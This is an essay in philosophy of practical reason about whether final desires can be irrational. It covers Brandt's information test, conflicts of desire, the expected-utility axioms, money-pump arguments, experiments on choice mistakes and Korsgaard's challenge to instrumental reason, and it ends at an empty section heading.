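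These last two replies depend on details about hunger, which a critic can change. Suppose the man is in pain and, like most people in pain, wants it to stop for its own sake. Death would stop it. The defender then has to say that the man should have an extremely weak desire to die, which his desire to go on living easily outweighs. This is less absurd than it sounds, because the desire is pro tanto. From the man's own point of view, dying has one thing in its favor and a great deal against it. The defender has to say something similar about a man who wants a bigger house and notices that killing his father for the inheritance would pay for it. Some people will deny that this man should have even a faint desire to kill his father, and they should reject the requirement or limit it further.

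Whether anyone has a reason to satisfy such requirements is a separate question.

### From means to ends

The only desires undermined so far have been desires for means. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, thinks this is not a coincidence. A man who wants to wear a garlic necklace because he irrationally believes in vampires has an irrational desire, but only a derivative one. A final desire does not depend on a belief about means that could turn out to be false.

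A specific desire can also depend on a false belief because it comes from a more general desire. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) gives the example of a desire to see a certain man hanged, which vanishes when the person learns that the man is the defense attorney and not the accused. Even if the person did not want the hanging as a means to anything else, the desire to see this man hanged came from a desire to see the criminal hanged, together with a false belief that this man was the criminal. As with the gin, the more general desire survives when the belief is corrected.

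People also criticize final desires for their effects. Hubin mentions a desire to watch the late show every night, which could get in the way of things that matter more to the viewer. She may have a good reason to get rid of it. Parfit argues, though, that the effects of having a desire bear on whether to have it, not on whether what one wants is worth wanting. If he knew that he would be tortured tomorrow, he might be better off wanting to be tortured, because he could then look forward to it. It would be rational to give himself that desire if he could, but the desire would still be irrational. By the same reasoning, the viewer's desire could be bad for her even if what she wants is worth wanting.

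### Brandt's test

The American philosopher Richard Brandt tried to extend the criticism to final desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He started from the idea that a rational desire is one that facts and logic have influenced as much as they can. His test is whether the desire would survive if the person repeatedly brought the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy". A desire is irrational if it would not survive the process, and rational if it would survive or if the process would produce it. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the process excludes rewards, punishments, evaluative language, the prestige of a therapist and artificially induced relaxation, because Brandt wanted to keep other people's values out.

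Hubin gives the example of a desire to have children, which would be irrational if it could not withstand repeated, vivid thoughts of dirty diapers, sleepless nights and endless squabbles. He adds that there may be something to say on the other side.

Brandt expected the process to affect final desires because he thought people acquire many of them by conditioning. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of her *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper illustrates this with someone who associated condensed milk with nurture as an infant and as an adult craves it to the exclusion of friendship. He might weaken the craving by repeatedly noticing the difference between milk and affection. The test therefore seems to let us criticize what a person wants for its own sake without first deciding what is good.

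However, Brandt's definition gives odd results. Brandt himself pointed out that some desires learned very early may resist any amount of information, and that these count as rational on his definition. Sennett objects that, by this definition, an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job, family and friends may have a rational desire to drink. Parfit remarks that, on Brandt's view, being "incurably insane" may be enough to make one's desires rational.

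Brandt also worried about condemning too many desires. Almost any learned desire might weaken if a person kept reminding herself how its object differs from whatever she originally associated it with. His examples were a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders would actually weaken it, not whenever the theory of conditioning makes this conceivable. Piper replies that this is no distinction, since what "would actually" happen is still hypothetical. She seems to be wrong, because a glass that would break if dropped differs from one that could conceivably break, even if nobody drops either. But Brandt's answer makes the rationality of a woman's love for her mother depend on how well her conditioning withstands such reminders.

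### Fading and being mistaken

The main problem is that exposure to facts can make a desire fade even if the desire wasn't mistaken. Hubin imagines that he wants tripe for dinner, but that the desire would not survive repeated vivid thoughts about where tripe comes from. He can't see why this should matter to his dinner plans. Or suppose that someone's desire to spend her life with her partner could not survive knowing every thought he has ever had. She will never know all his thoughts, and her desire might disappear only because she is insecure. In a more extreme case, vivid awareness of the facts puts the brain into a state in which the person can't desire anything.

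Hubin concludes that we should ask whether a desire *should* go when the person learns the facts, not whether it *would*. His example of one that should go is an investor's desire to buy stock in a company called Megamotors, which she expects to rise but which is about to crash. If she learned this, she would stop wanting the stock, and she would be right to, because she wants to make money and the stock is a bad way to do it. That reason depends only on her other desire and the facts about means, so we don't need Brandt's test to explain it.

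Sennett also points out that drugs and reward schedules can change desires, and nobody thinks that this reveals which desires were irrational. Brandt needs to explain why a change caused by information is different. His requirement that the information be vivid and repeated makes this harder, since a person can normally take in a fact without hearing it many times. If the twentieth repetition removes a desire that the first did not affect, it is hard to believe that learning something made the difference.

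Brandt could answer that most people would prefer desires they would keep after learning the facts, and that other desires tend to do them harm. This may well be true, but he conceded that the argument does not work on someone who cares about neither happiness nor avoiding that sort of inner conflict. The argument gives people a reason to apply the test only if they already want something that applying it would get them.

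A better reply is to count only some of the ways a desire can fade. Piper says that the craving for condensed milk rests on the mistaken assumption that nurture and condensed milk always go together. She also describes an adult whose aversion to play began when his parents punished him for playing, and says that it rests on the false assumption that play and punishment are generally connected. If these desires fade when the person sees that there is no such connection, he has corrected a mistake. But someone can like tripe without assuming anything about where it comes from, so if his desire fades when he finds out, he has merely been put off. With this restriction, Brandt could agree with Hubin that only some desires should go and still say that these sometimes include final desires.

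It is hard to say where the false assumption is. If the man craves condensed milk because he still believes, perhaps unconsciously, that it will give him what affection gives, he is mistaken about means, and his craving is not a final desire, even if it feels like one. If he has no such belief and simply wants condensed milk because of his childhood, his history explains the desire, but nothing in it is false. Hubin allows for this second possibility with the example of a woman who so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a faucet that she now wants to turn on faucets for its own sake. Her desire began with the connection between faucets and drinks but no longer depends on it, so she could still have the desire even if she knew everything about how faucets work.

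The grass counter could be in the same position. His desire passes Brandt's test if he knows what he is missing and still wants to count. It fails if vivid thoughts of all the remaining lawns would make him give up in despair, even though he would not have discovered that he was wrong about anything.

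## What makes a set of desires inconsistent

Moderate Humeans also criticize people's preferences for being inconsistent with one another, which can happen without any false belief. Since preferences are neither true nor false, it isn't obvious what makes them inconsistent. Desires aren't inconsistent just because they can't all come true, although that is the natural first guess.

People often have conflicting desires. Richardson (2009), in *Thinking about Conflicts of Desire*, describes such a conflict as desiring two things while recognizing that they can't both happen. A man with a toothache wants to go to the dentist to get the tooth fixed, but also wants not to go because it will hurt. A woman on a riverbank sees two strangers drowning and wants to save each of them, but can reach only one. Neither person seems to have made a mistake. Most people would think worse of the woman if she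 resolved her conflict by no longer caring about one of the strangers.

The same pattern is a fault in beliefs, since someone who believes both that the dentist is open today and that he is closed must be wrong about something. It is also a fault in intentions. Verdejo (2020), in *Norms for pure desire*, discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who might want both to play basketball and to finish writing a chapter today, knowing that he can't do both. There is nothing wrong with wanting both, since these are only pro tanto desires, but if he plans to do both, he is planning something he knows he can't do.

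### Desires that cannot all come true

Some philosophers deny that desires are an exception. Simon Blackburn is one, and Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, include desires in a general theory of coherence. They start from the idea that each attitude has conditions under which it and the world fit each other. A belief fits when it is true, and an intention fits when the person carries it out. A set of attitudes is coherent just in case there is a logically possible world where:

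1. every attitude in the set fits the world, and
2. the person's mind is still as the set describes it, including any attitudes she lacks.

Contradictory beliefs fail the first condition. The second covers cases like the shopper who intends to buy groceries and believes she won't unless she now intends to get on her bike, but doesn't intend to get on it. In any world where she buys the groceries as she intends and her belief is true, she does intend to get on her bike, so the original description no longer fits her.

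If we apply the theory to desires, those of the man with toothache seem inconsistent, since there is no possible world in which he both goes to the dentist and doesn't go. Fullhart and Martinez recognize this problem and offer two ways to avoid it.

The first way out relies on the fact that many conflicting desires are instrumental. Someone at a party wants to leave so that she'll be rested and wants to stay so that she'll have fun. On their account, each of these desires consists of a more general desire and a belief about what usually serves it, and there are possible worlds where she gets both rest and fun. They accept that conflicting final desires are incoherent, such as those of someone who wants sleep more than fun and also wants fun more than sleep. That person does seem incoherent. But the woman on the riverbank may want to save each stranger for his own sake, without wanting either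 more than the other. She also believes that she can't save both, and there is no possible world where this belief is true and both desires are satisfied. So their account still counts her as incoherent.

It has the same result for anyone who has a final desire to do something she believes she won't do, as Fullhart and Martinez accept. Suppose an injured dancer wants, for its own sake, to dance again and believes she never will. Her situation is sad, but her attitudes don't seem to clash.

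The other response is to say that a desire fits the world when its object is desirable. Staying at the party can be desirable in one respect and leaving in another. Saving each stranger can be desirable, and so can dancing again, even if it will never happen. This gets the cases right, but it assumes that a desire is correct or mistaken depending on the value of its object, which Humeans deny. A Humean who wants to use joint satisfiability therefore has to accept what it implies about the dancer and the woman on the riverbank.

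Verdejo defends a narrower norm, that a person ought not to have two desires at the same time whose contents themselves contradict each other. Bratman's two desires don't break this norm, because playing basketball and finishing a chapter are incompatible only given what he knows about his day. Theresa, a character in Verdejo's example, does break it. She is very well informed about politics, and she wants Britain to leave the European Union but also wants it to remain. She can give convincing reasons for each, but her friends stop taking her seriously on the subject.

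He argues that people can't have an attitude toward a content unless they grasp its basic logical relations. Someone who claims to want a wall to be green, but doesn't want it to be any color, doesn't seem to understand what she claims to want. This may be right, but the example is about failing to want something that one's desire obviously involves, whereas Theresa understands that leaving rules out remaining.

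Neil Sinhababu gives the counterexample of someone who wants to stay single and also wants to marry George Clooney, and sees nothing wrong with having both desires. Verdejo replies that if Clooney proposed and asked whether this person wanted to marry him, "I do, and I also want not to" would not be a reasonable answer. But someone who proposes is asking what the other person wants on balance. "Part of me would love to, but I'd hate to stop being single" is a sensible answer, and it reports two pro tanto desires with contradictory contents. Theresa's friends probably lose patience because they likewise take her to be saying which outcome she prefers. Verdejo also suggests that Sinhababu's case may involve only conflicting reasons or conflicting instrumental desires. But one could say this about nearly every ordinary conflict, including the man's about the dentist, and then the norm would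 forbid very little.

People whose desires rarely conflict may well have easier lives. *Moral Rationalism and the Normative Status of Desiderative Coherence* (2010) argues that coherence among desires has this kind of practical value, and sometimes moral value, but is not tied to rationality. This seems right for pro tanto desires.

### Four conditions on preferences

The person who wants sleep more than fun and fun more than sleep is different because she is comparing the two. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, call preference a two-place attitude, because a person prefers one thing to another, whereas she believes or intends a single thing. Preferences can therefore clash even when their objects are compatible. Baker and Woods, in *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency*, argue more generally that attitudes can clash without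 having inconsistent contents, and that such clashes are common. Preferring tea to coffee and coffee to tea seems to be an example, since a person could drink both.

Decision theorists give consistency among preferences an exact meaning. In their notation, A ≻ B means that the person prefers A to B, A ∼ B means that she is indifferent between them, and A ≿ B means that one or the other is true. The options include lotteries, so that pA + (1 − p)B is a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The standard theory has four conditions, which apply to all options A, B and C:

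1. Completeness: the person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. In symbols, A ≻ B or B ≻ A or A ∼ B.
2. Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. In symbols, if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
3. Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the one in the middle. In symbols, if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a p strictly between 0 and 1 such that B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C.
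4. Independence: mixing the same third option into two others, in the same proportion, does not change how she ranks them. In symbols, for any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.

Transitivity has the widest support. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates it, and most philosophers consider this clearly irrational, although Larry Temkin has questioned whether even "better than" is transitive. Dietrich and colleagues separate the condition into four, depending on whether each step is a preference or an indifference. The version in which both steps are indifferences is less secure. In a long series of cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, a man who can't taste a single grain may be indifferent between each cup and the next but still prefer the first cup to the final one.

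A person violates continuity if she prefers two pounds to one pound, and one pound to death, but would always take one pound for certain over a gamble between two pounds and death, however small the chance of death. People accept such gambles when they cross busy roads to save a pound, so her refusal is less sensible than it sounds. Continuity is harder to defend against someone who gives one thing absolute priority, such as never betraying a friend, and would not accept any risk of betrayal for a small gain.

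Completeness is more controversial. Suppose a woman has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her mother, and after much thought she prefers neither. Adding a hundred pounds to the salary doesn't change this, even though she prefers the better-paid job to the original one. If she had been indifferent between the original job and staying, she would prefer the better-paid job to staying. So she neither prefers one of the original options nor is indifferent between them, which violates completeness.

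This doesn't seem incoherent. The other three conditions concern how her attitudes to different options fit together, whereas completeness requires her to have an attitude to every pair. She will have to choose one option, but she can do so without preferring it. Dietrich and colleagues also argue that, on Broome's account of reasoning, a person can reason her way to attitudes that her existing ones require, but reasoning does not in general make her attitudes complete. If they are right, this woman may be unable to satisfy completeness by reasoning.

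The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who compared two choices. In the first, a person chooses between a million pounds for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, she chooses between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million, with nothing if she loses. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of five million in the second.

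To see why this violates independence, let L be a lottery that gives five million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. In both choices, the person picks either a million or L and has an 11% chance of getting it. The remaining 89% gives her a million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever she picks. Independence requires that this shared part not affect her preference, so anyone who picks the million in the first choice should also pick it in the second.

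Defenders of independence think this reasoning should persuade people to change one of their answers. Critics reply that the shared part matters because it makes a million certain only in the first choice, and valuing certainty isn't obviously irrational. One can also try to remove the violation by describing the outcomes differently, so that getting nothing after turning down a sure million counts as worse than just getting nothing.

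### What the utility theorem proves

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks lotteries as if by a single calculation. There is a way to assign a number u(x), called a utility, to each outcome x so that she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. To find the expected utility of a lottery, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

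EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries in this way meets the four conditions. The numbers are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ.

The theorem does not prove that anyone's preferences meet the conditions, or that they should. Allais's choices suggest that many people's preferences do not. Anyone who thinks rationality requires independence needs a separate argument for it, because the theorem only shows what follows if the conditions are met.

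The word "utility" is also easy to misunderstand. If a person prefers tea to coffee, tea gets the higher number because she prefers it, not the other way around. The numbers need not measure pleasure or well-being, and she need not calculate anything.

### A consistent monster and an inconsistent holidaymaker

Hume's man prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Suppose the world could end without anything scratching his finger first, and give his outcomes these utilities:

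| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| The world survives and his finger is unhurt | 10 |
| The world ends and his finger is unhurt | 4 |
| The world survives and his finger has a scratch | 0 |

The 4 means he is indifferent between the end of the world for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the scratch, since 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.

Suppose he can now choose between two lotteries. The first gives him a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the scratch. The second gives him a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance that the world ends.

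- First lottery: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- Second lottery: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

He chooses the second lottery, preferring a 70% chance that everyone dies to a 50% chance of a scratch. He isn't reckless, though. If the first lottery carried only a 40% chance of the scratch, its expected utility would be 6 and he would choose it.

He violates none of the four conditions. Every lottery over these outcomes has an expected utility, and any two numbers can be compared, so his preferences are complete. "At least as high as" is transitive for numbers, so his preferences are transitive too. Continuity holds because any number between two others is a weighted average of them. Independence holds because mixing the same third option into two lotteries, leaving each with probability p, multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p without changing its sign.

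We can compare him with a kind and modest woman who is choosing where to spend a week's holiday. She cares about scenery, food and an easy journey. For scenery she ranks the mountains first, then the seaside, then the city. For food she ranks the seaside first, then the city, then the mountains. For the journey she ranks the city first, then the mountains, then the seaside. When she compares two places, she prefers the one that does better on two of the three counts.

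This seems a reasonable way to choose, but it makes her preferences intransitive. She prefers the mountains to the seaside for the scenery and the journey, the seaside to the city for the scenery and the food, and the city to the mountains for the food and the journey. No assignment of utilities can represent these preferences, because the mountains would need a higher utility than the seaside, the seaside than the city, and the city than the mountains. Decision theorists often add that a trader could exploit such preferences with a money pump.

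No two of her preferences contradict each other, so the inconsistency among the three needs explaining. Fullhart and Martinez say that preferring one thing to another involves judging it better. If so, she has three judgments that can't all be true. Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, gives a similar but more cautious explanation, based on the idea that attitudes are irrational together when they can't all succeed. If her preferences are comparative desires, each succeeds only if the place she prefers has more of some property than the other, and three places can't each have more of it than the next in a circle.

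That property must be different from her preferring the place. She does prefer each place to the next, so three claims that only reported her preferences would all be true. As with conflicting desires, explaining the inconsistency seems to require a standard outside her preferences that they are supposed to meet.

Fink also considers preferences that aren't based on any such comparison. Her preference for the mountains over the seaside might just be an intention to go to the mountains and not the seaside if she goes to either. This intention fails only if she goes to the seaside. All three intentions therefore succeed if she stays at home, and one must fail only if she has to go to one of the three places. Fink admits that his simple account then doesn't count the cycle as irrational when she can avoid all three places, which he regards as a considerable drawback. A Humean who wants to count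 every cycle as irrational without appealing to value needs a different explanation.

Even if all four conditions are requirements of rationality, they restrict only the pattern of a person's preferences. A, B and C can stand for anything. The man would be just as consistent, though harmless, if the table had a wet afternoon in place of the end of the world and the numbers stayed the same. The woman would be just as inconsistent if her three options were massacres rather than holidays. The grass counter also meets the conditions if he ranks lotteries by how many blades he can expect to count.

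The four conditions also don't require a person's preferences to share any theme or purpose. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, distinguish attitudes that positively cohere from random, unrelated ones that merely avoid incoherence. The conditions don't even specify which of her preferences the holidaymaker should give up. She could break the cycle by reversing any one of the three, without learning anything new about the mountains, the seaside or the city.

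## Why inconsistency should count against an agent

Someone who calls the grass counter irrational has to claim that counting grass isn't worth wanting for its own sake, and the grass counter can reply that this is only the critic's opinion. The holidaymaker prefers the mountains to the seaside, the seaside to the city, and the city to the mountains. She can't give the same reply, because a critic can show that her preferences are inconsistent by comparing them with one another, without having any opinion about the three places.

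This seems to make inconsistency the one criticism of final desires that a Humean can accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel case about beliefs. Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal may think Ravi is right about income taxes, an anarcho-capitalist may think he is right about taxes in general, and someone with no political views may have no idea which belief he should keep. All three can agree that he shouldn't hold both.

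But the criticism of the holidaymaker relies on more than her own attitudes. It also relies on the claim that nobody should have preferences in this pattern, which she need not accept. She might say that this is simply how she likes her holidays. The critic then has to explain what is wrong with the pattern without appealing to values she doesn't share. The best-known explanation is that her preferences would lead her to lose something she cares about.

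### The money pump

Suppose she has a voucher for a week in the mountains. A trader who knows her preferences has vouchers for the seaside and the city, and charges 1 pound per trade. Each of her preferences is strong enough that she would pay the fee to act on it, even if she had already paid it once or twice.

| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mountains | City | 1 |
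| Second | City | Seaside | 2 |
| Third | Seaside | Mountains | 3 |

She accepts each trade because she prefers what she receives to what she gives up. She ends up with the voucher she started with and three pounds less. If the trader repeats the trades, she will have lost six.

The fee can be something other than money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, assumes only that anyone who prefers one thing to another would accept at least a tiny loss in something she cares about to get it. Without this assumption, she could escape the pump by refusing every trade that involved such a loss.

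The obvious objection is that she could see what was coming. Suppose the trader tells her in advance that he will make at most these three offers and will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can work out what to do by starting from the end, a method called backward induction:

1. If she reached the third offer, she would have the seaside and would pay to swap it for the mountains.
2. So accepting the second offer would leave her with the mountains, three pounds down. Refusing it would leave her with the city, one pound down. She prefers the city, so she would refuse.
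3. So accepting the first offer would get her the city for one pound. She prefers this to the mountains for nothing, so she accepts.

She pays one pound and gets a holiday she prefers to the one she had. Gustafsson agrees that the standard money pump fails against an agent with foresight. He adds that if a pump works only because the trader knows more than his customer, it doesn't show that she is irrational.

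An earlier paper, *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes a pump that works even on people who look ahead, provided that the trader is persistent. But the reasoning behind it requires the customer to trust that she would choose rationally at points she could reach only by first choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, look for a pump that does not need this assumption. Gustafsson's book uses one that he calls the Upfront Money Pump. The holidaymaker again starts with the mountains, and the trader announces the whole series:

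1. She can pay one pound now, keep the mountains, and hear no more offers.
2. If she refuses, he will offer her the seaside in exchange for the mountains, free of charge.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer her the city in exchange for the mountains, also free of charge.

If she refused all three offers, she would keep the mountains for nothing. But she can predict that she would accept the third, because she prefers the city to the mountains. So at the second offer she is choosing between the seaside and the city, and she would take the seaside. That makes the first offer a choice between the mountains for a pound and the seaside for nothing. She prefers the mountains by more than a pound, so she pays for a voucher she already had, in effect to protect herself from her own later choices. Each choice this reasoning recommends ends the series, so she never has to predict what she would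 do after making a mistake.

She might decide at the start to refuse everything and then stick to her decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and *Money Pump with Foresight* considers it as an alternative to backward induction. Gustafsson rules it out by assuming that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still open. If she reached the third offer, she would have to turn down the city to keep her resolution, even though she preferred it to the mountains. Resolute choice is an awkward defense of her preferences, since it works only if she doesn't act on one of them. Still, a person who keeps a resolution often turns down something she would now rather have, and we don't usually conclude that she was wrong to want it.

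She might also say that the mountains are worth less to her when she has paid for something she could have had free. Gustafsson replies that if people could distinguish outcomes as finely as they liked, no series of choices would break a rule of consistency. Broome uses this point to pose a dilemma for moderate Humeans.

### No one is offering it

Few people will ever meet a trader who knows all their preferences and has the right vouchers. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situation she happens to be in. He argues that if a set of preferences would force her to act irrationally in some possible situation, it is irrational in every situation. He isn't trying to show that preferences without cycles are useful or that cycles are likely to do harm.

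This answers the objection but changes the argument. The argument began with a loss the holidaymaker would mind, and she can now be sure she will never suffer it. The argument now depends on two principles about rationality: that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for nothing, and that preferences are irrational if they would lead to irrational conduct anywhere. Both are plausible, but neither came from her.

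Many philosophers conclude that being vulnerable to a money pump is a sign of irrationality, not what makes a person irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they doubt that a hypothetical loss, which only someone with full knowledge of her mind could inflict, can make her irrational now. If they are right, we still need to explain what that irrationality consists in.

Pumps also support some conditions better than others. Gustafsson thinks they support completeness, transitivity and independence, but he finds only something close to a pump for continuity. The case for completeness is weaker than the case against cycles. The woman in the earlier example can't rank a job abroad against staying near her mother, even when the job pays a hundred pounds more. If she has the better-paid offer, she could give it up to stay near her mother, and then give that up for the job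 at the original salary. Neither exchange goes against her preferences, but she would end up a hundred pounds worse off than if she had done nothing.

Unlike the holidaymaker, she has no preference that leads her to make these exchanges. She could stop after the first one, or never make it. Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle, that if a series of choices is irrational but the person's preferences and beliefs are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational by itself. Someone who thinks the woman may be rational can reject this principle and say that she only has to remember what she gave up.

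### Better by whose standard?

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) mostly argues that inconsistency gives an agent an incentive to reform. In one example, an imaginary software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, switches to a $7 version with morning classes, and then saves $1 by switching to a version valid only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. If the assistant prefers its user to have more money, it has a reason to change how it chooses. In a note, however, Grace doubts that a genuinely incoherent creature should necessarily want to reform by its own standards.

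An incoherent agent, however, has no single standard by which to judge the reform. The holidaymaker would rather have the mountains and her three pounds than the mountains alone, so by this preference the trades harmed her. But by her other preferences each of the three trades was an improvement, and the loss is just their combined result. Similarly, someone who values an apple at exactly one pound and also at exactly two can swap two pounds for an apple, and then the apple for one pound, without minding either swap. Other people will say that she has lost a pound, but her own valuations seem to imply that she has lost nothing, so it is unclear why she should correct them.

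The holidaymaker's two assessments are less evenly matched than this suggests. We can conclude from three separate improvements that she is better off overall only by chaining her preferences together, and only someone who accepts transitivity is committed to doing that. But she directly prefers having the extra three pounds, so her own attitudes do count against where she ended up.

It doesn't follow that they count in favor of becoming consistent. She could avoid the loss by refusing the third trade, or by staying away from traders. If she instead gave up her preference for the city over the mountains, she would choose the mountains whenever those were the only two options, which would also be a loss by her present preferences. Reversing either of her other preferences would lead to a similar loss. An agent whose preferences were inconsistent about nearly everything might have no settled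 view about whether becoming consistent was worth such a loss.

Most people, however, have many preferences that fit together, and they may also want to be consistent. If the holidaymaker does, her critic can appeal to that desire as well as to her other preferences.

### Do people think they have made a mistake?

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory, made the popular pair of choices in Allais's problem and so violated independence. After thinking about it, he reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave people choices of this kind along with arguments for and against independence, and many continued to violate it even after seeing a clear case in its favor.

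Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count that study among the closest precedents for theirs. They point out that the earlier experiments either offered no incentives, looked only at particular choices, or collected only some of the evidence needed to identify a mistake. Their own experiment had three stages.

In the first, subjects decided which rules they wanted to govern their choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The experimenters offered six consistency rules, including transitivity and independence, and explained them with colored circles instead of symbols. If a subject had picked the transitivity rule and chose lottery A over B and B over C, she would automatically get A rather than C if the choice between those two counted for payment. If she had not picked the rule, she would make that choice herself.

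People might pick rules just to please the experimenters or to save effort, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule. Under the reverse of transitivity, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C would choose C over A. Subjects picked the standard rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones only about 10%. According to their appendix, 60% of subjects picked all six standard rules, and 64.5% picked none of the reversed ones. Judging from the percentages, there were probably about 110 subjects.

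In the second stage, subjects chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had picked a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. In the third stage, subjects saw each rule they had picked next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, withdraw the rule, do some of each, or leave both as they were. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, withdrew the rule in 13%, and kept both in just over a third.

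So people often treat a violation as their own mistake, and when they resolve the conflict they usually side with the rule. This result is more favorable to the rules than Slovic and Tversky's, but the two are hard to compare because Slovic and Tversky asked about independence, which is more controversial than most of the other rules, while 47% is an average over all six.

The subjects who changed their choices may also have had different motives. In a shorter online experiment about independence, people with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to revise their choices to fit the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck regard this as only suggestive, but it isn't what we would expect if people changed their choices only because they understood the rule better. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that experiments of this kind all involve some "education"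 or "preaching", and some subjects may simply defer to a rule that someone explains to them.

Suppose, though, that every subject who changed her choices did so because she understood and accepted the rule. A critic could then fairly say that these subjects had failed by their own standards. This would not show that rationality requires everyone to follow the rule. Many people accept the bad rule that a roulette wheel is due to land on black after a long run of reds, and its popularity doesn't make it a requirement of reason. These subjects' acceptance of the rule also wouldn't give the critic an objection to someone who saw the same conflict but no need to resolve it. If consistency matters only to people who want to be consistent, wanting to be consistent is just another desire that some people have and others lack.

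### Korsgaard's challenge

A Humean could give up on transitivity and fall back on the means-end requirement, which is harder to doubt. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that Humeans aren't entitled to that requirement either.

Part of the problem is explaining where the requirement gets its authority. It is supposed to apply to people whatever they want, so its authority can't depend on any particular desire. A general desire to take the means to one's ends wouldn't help, because a person might lack it. Even a person who had it would be required to take the means to satisfying it only if the requirement already applied to her. If one requirement of reason has authority that doesn't come from desire, Humeans can't object to other requirements merely because their authority isn't supposed to come from desire either. Finlay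 describes how Korsgaard and other rationalists use this point to defend moral requirements.

Korsgaard also argues that the requirement cannot stand alone. A person can fail to take the means to her end only if her end can differ from whatever she is actually pursuing. Korsgaard thinks Hume leaves no room for such a difference, because he identifies a person's end with what he wants most and treats his conduct as the test of what he wants most. Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, spells out the difficulty by combining two Humean claims:

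1. People do whatever maximizes the expected satisfaction of their desires.
2. It is rational for people to do whatever maximizes the expected satisfaction of their desires.

If both claims are true, and "desires" means the same thing in each, nobody ever acts irrationally.

Korsgaard's example is Howard, a man in his thirties who will not live past fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He refuses because he has a horror of injections. He has no false beliefs and no secret wish to die young, and he agrees that a long and happy life is a greater good than avoiding the needle. He seems to be irrational. But if his actions show what he wants most, then he most wants to avoid the injections, and refusing them is an excellent means to that end.

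To criticize Howard, we have to say that he ought to pursue a long life instead of the end he is pursuing. On Korsgaard's view, this gives one of his ends an authority that the other lacks, and that authority can't come from the means-end requirement.

Sinhababu replies that we should measure the strength of desires differently in the two Humean claims. A person's actions depend on how strongly each desire moves her at the moment, which varies with how vividly she sees or imagines its object. But what it is rational for her to do depends on the standing strength of her desires, which stays the same as vivid images come and go. We rely on standing strength when we say that a sleeping smoker wants to quit more than he wants to smoke, though we know he would light up in a smoky bar.

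Suppose Howard's desire to live past fifty has a standing strength of 10 and his desire to avoid injections has a standing strength of 4. In the clinic he pictures the needle vividly, which triples the force of his aversion to 12, while old age remains a distant idea with a force of 10. He refuses the injection because his aversion has more force at that moment, but his refusal is irrational because his desire to live past fifty has the greater standing strength.

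Korsgaard anticipated this kind of reply and objects that it requires people to act on what they "really" want even when they are tempted not to, which goes beyond requiring them to take the means to their ends. Sinhababu sees no reason why a Humean must measure desires by their force at the moment of action. A Humean would have to do so only if they relied on a traditional argument for Humeanism, that having a reason requires being motivated and being motivated requires a desire. He would abandon that argument and defend the theory by how well it fits our judgments about cases. For example, a man who is trying to quit smoking has no more reason to smoke in a bar than while jogging, even though he is more strongly tempted in the bar.

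This reply shows that a Humean can allow irrational action. It also concedes something to Korsgaard, since the principle that standing desires count and momentary urges don't is a requirement that none of Howard's desires establishes. But the principle does not favor any particular ends. If Howard's standing horror of injections were stronger than his standing desire to live past fifty, Sinhababu's theory would make it rational for him to refuse, even if he still thought a long life was the greater good.

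### Doubts about the means-end norm

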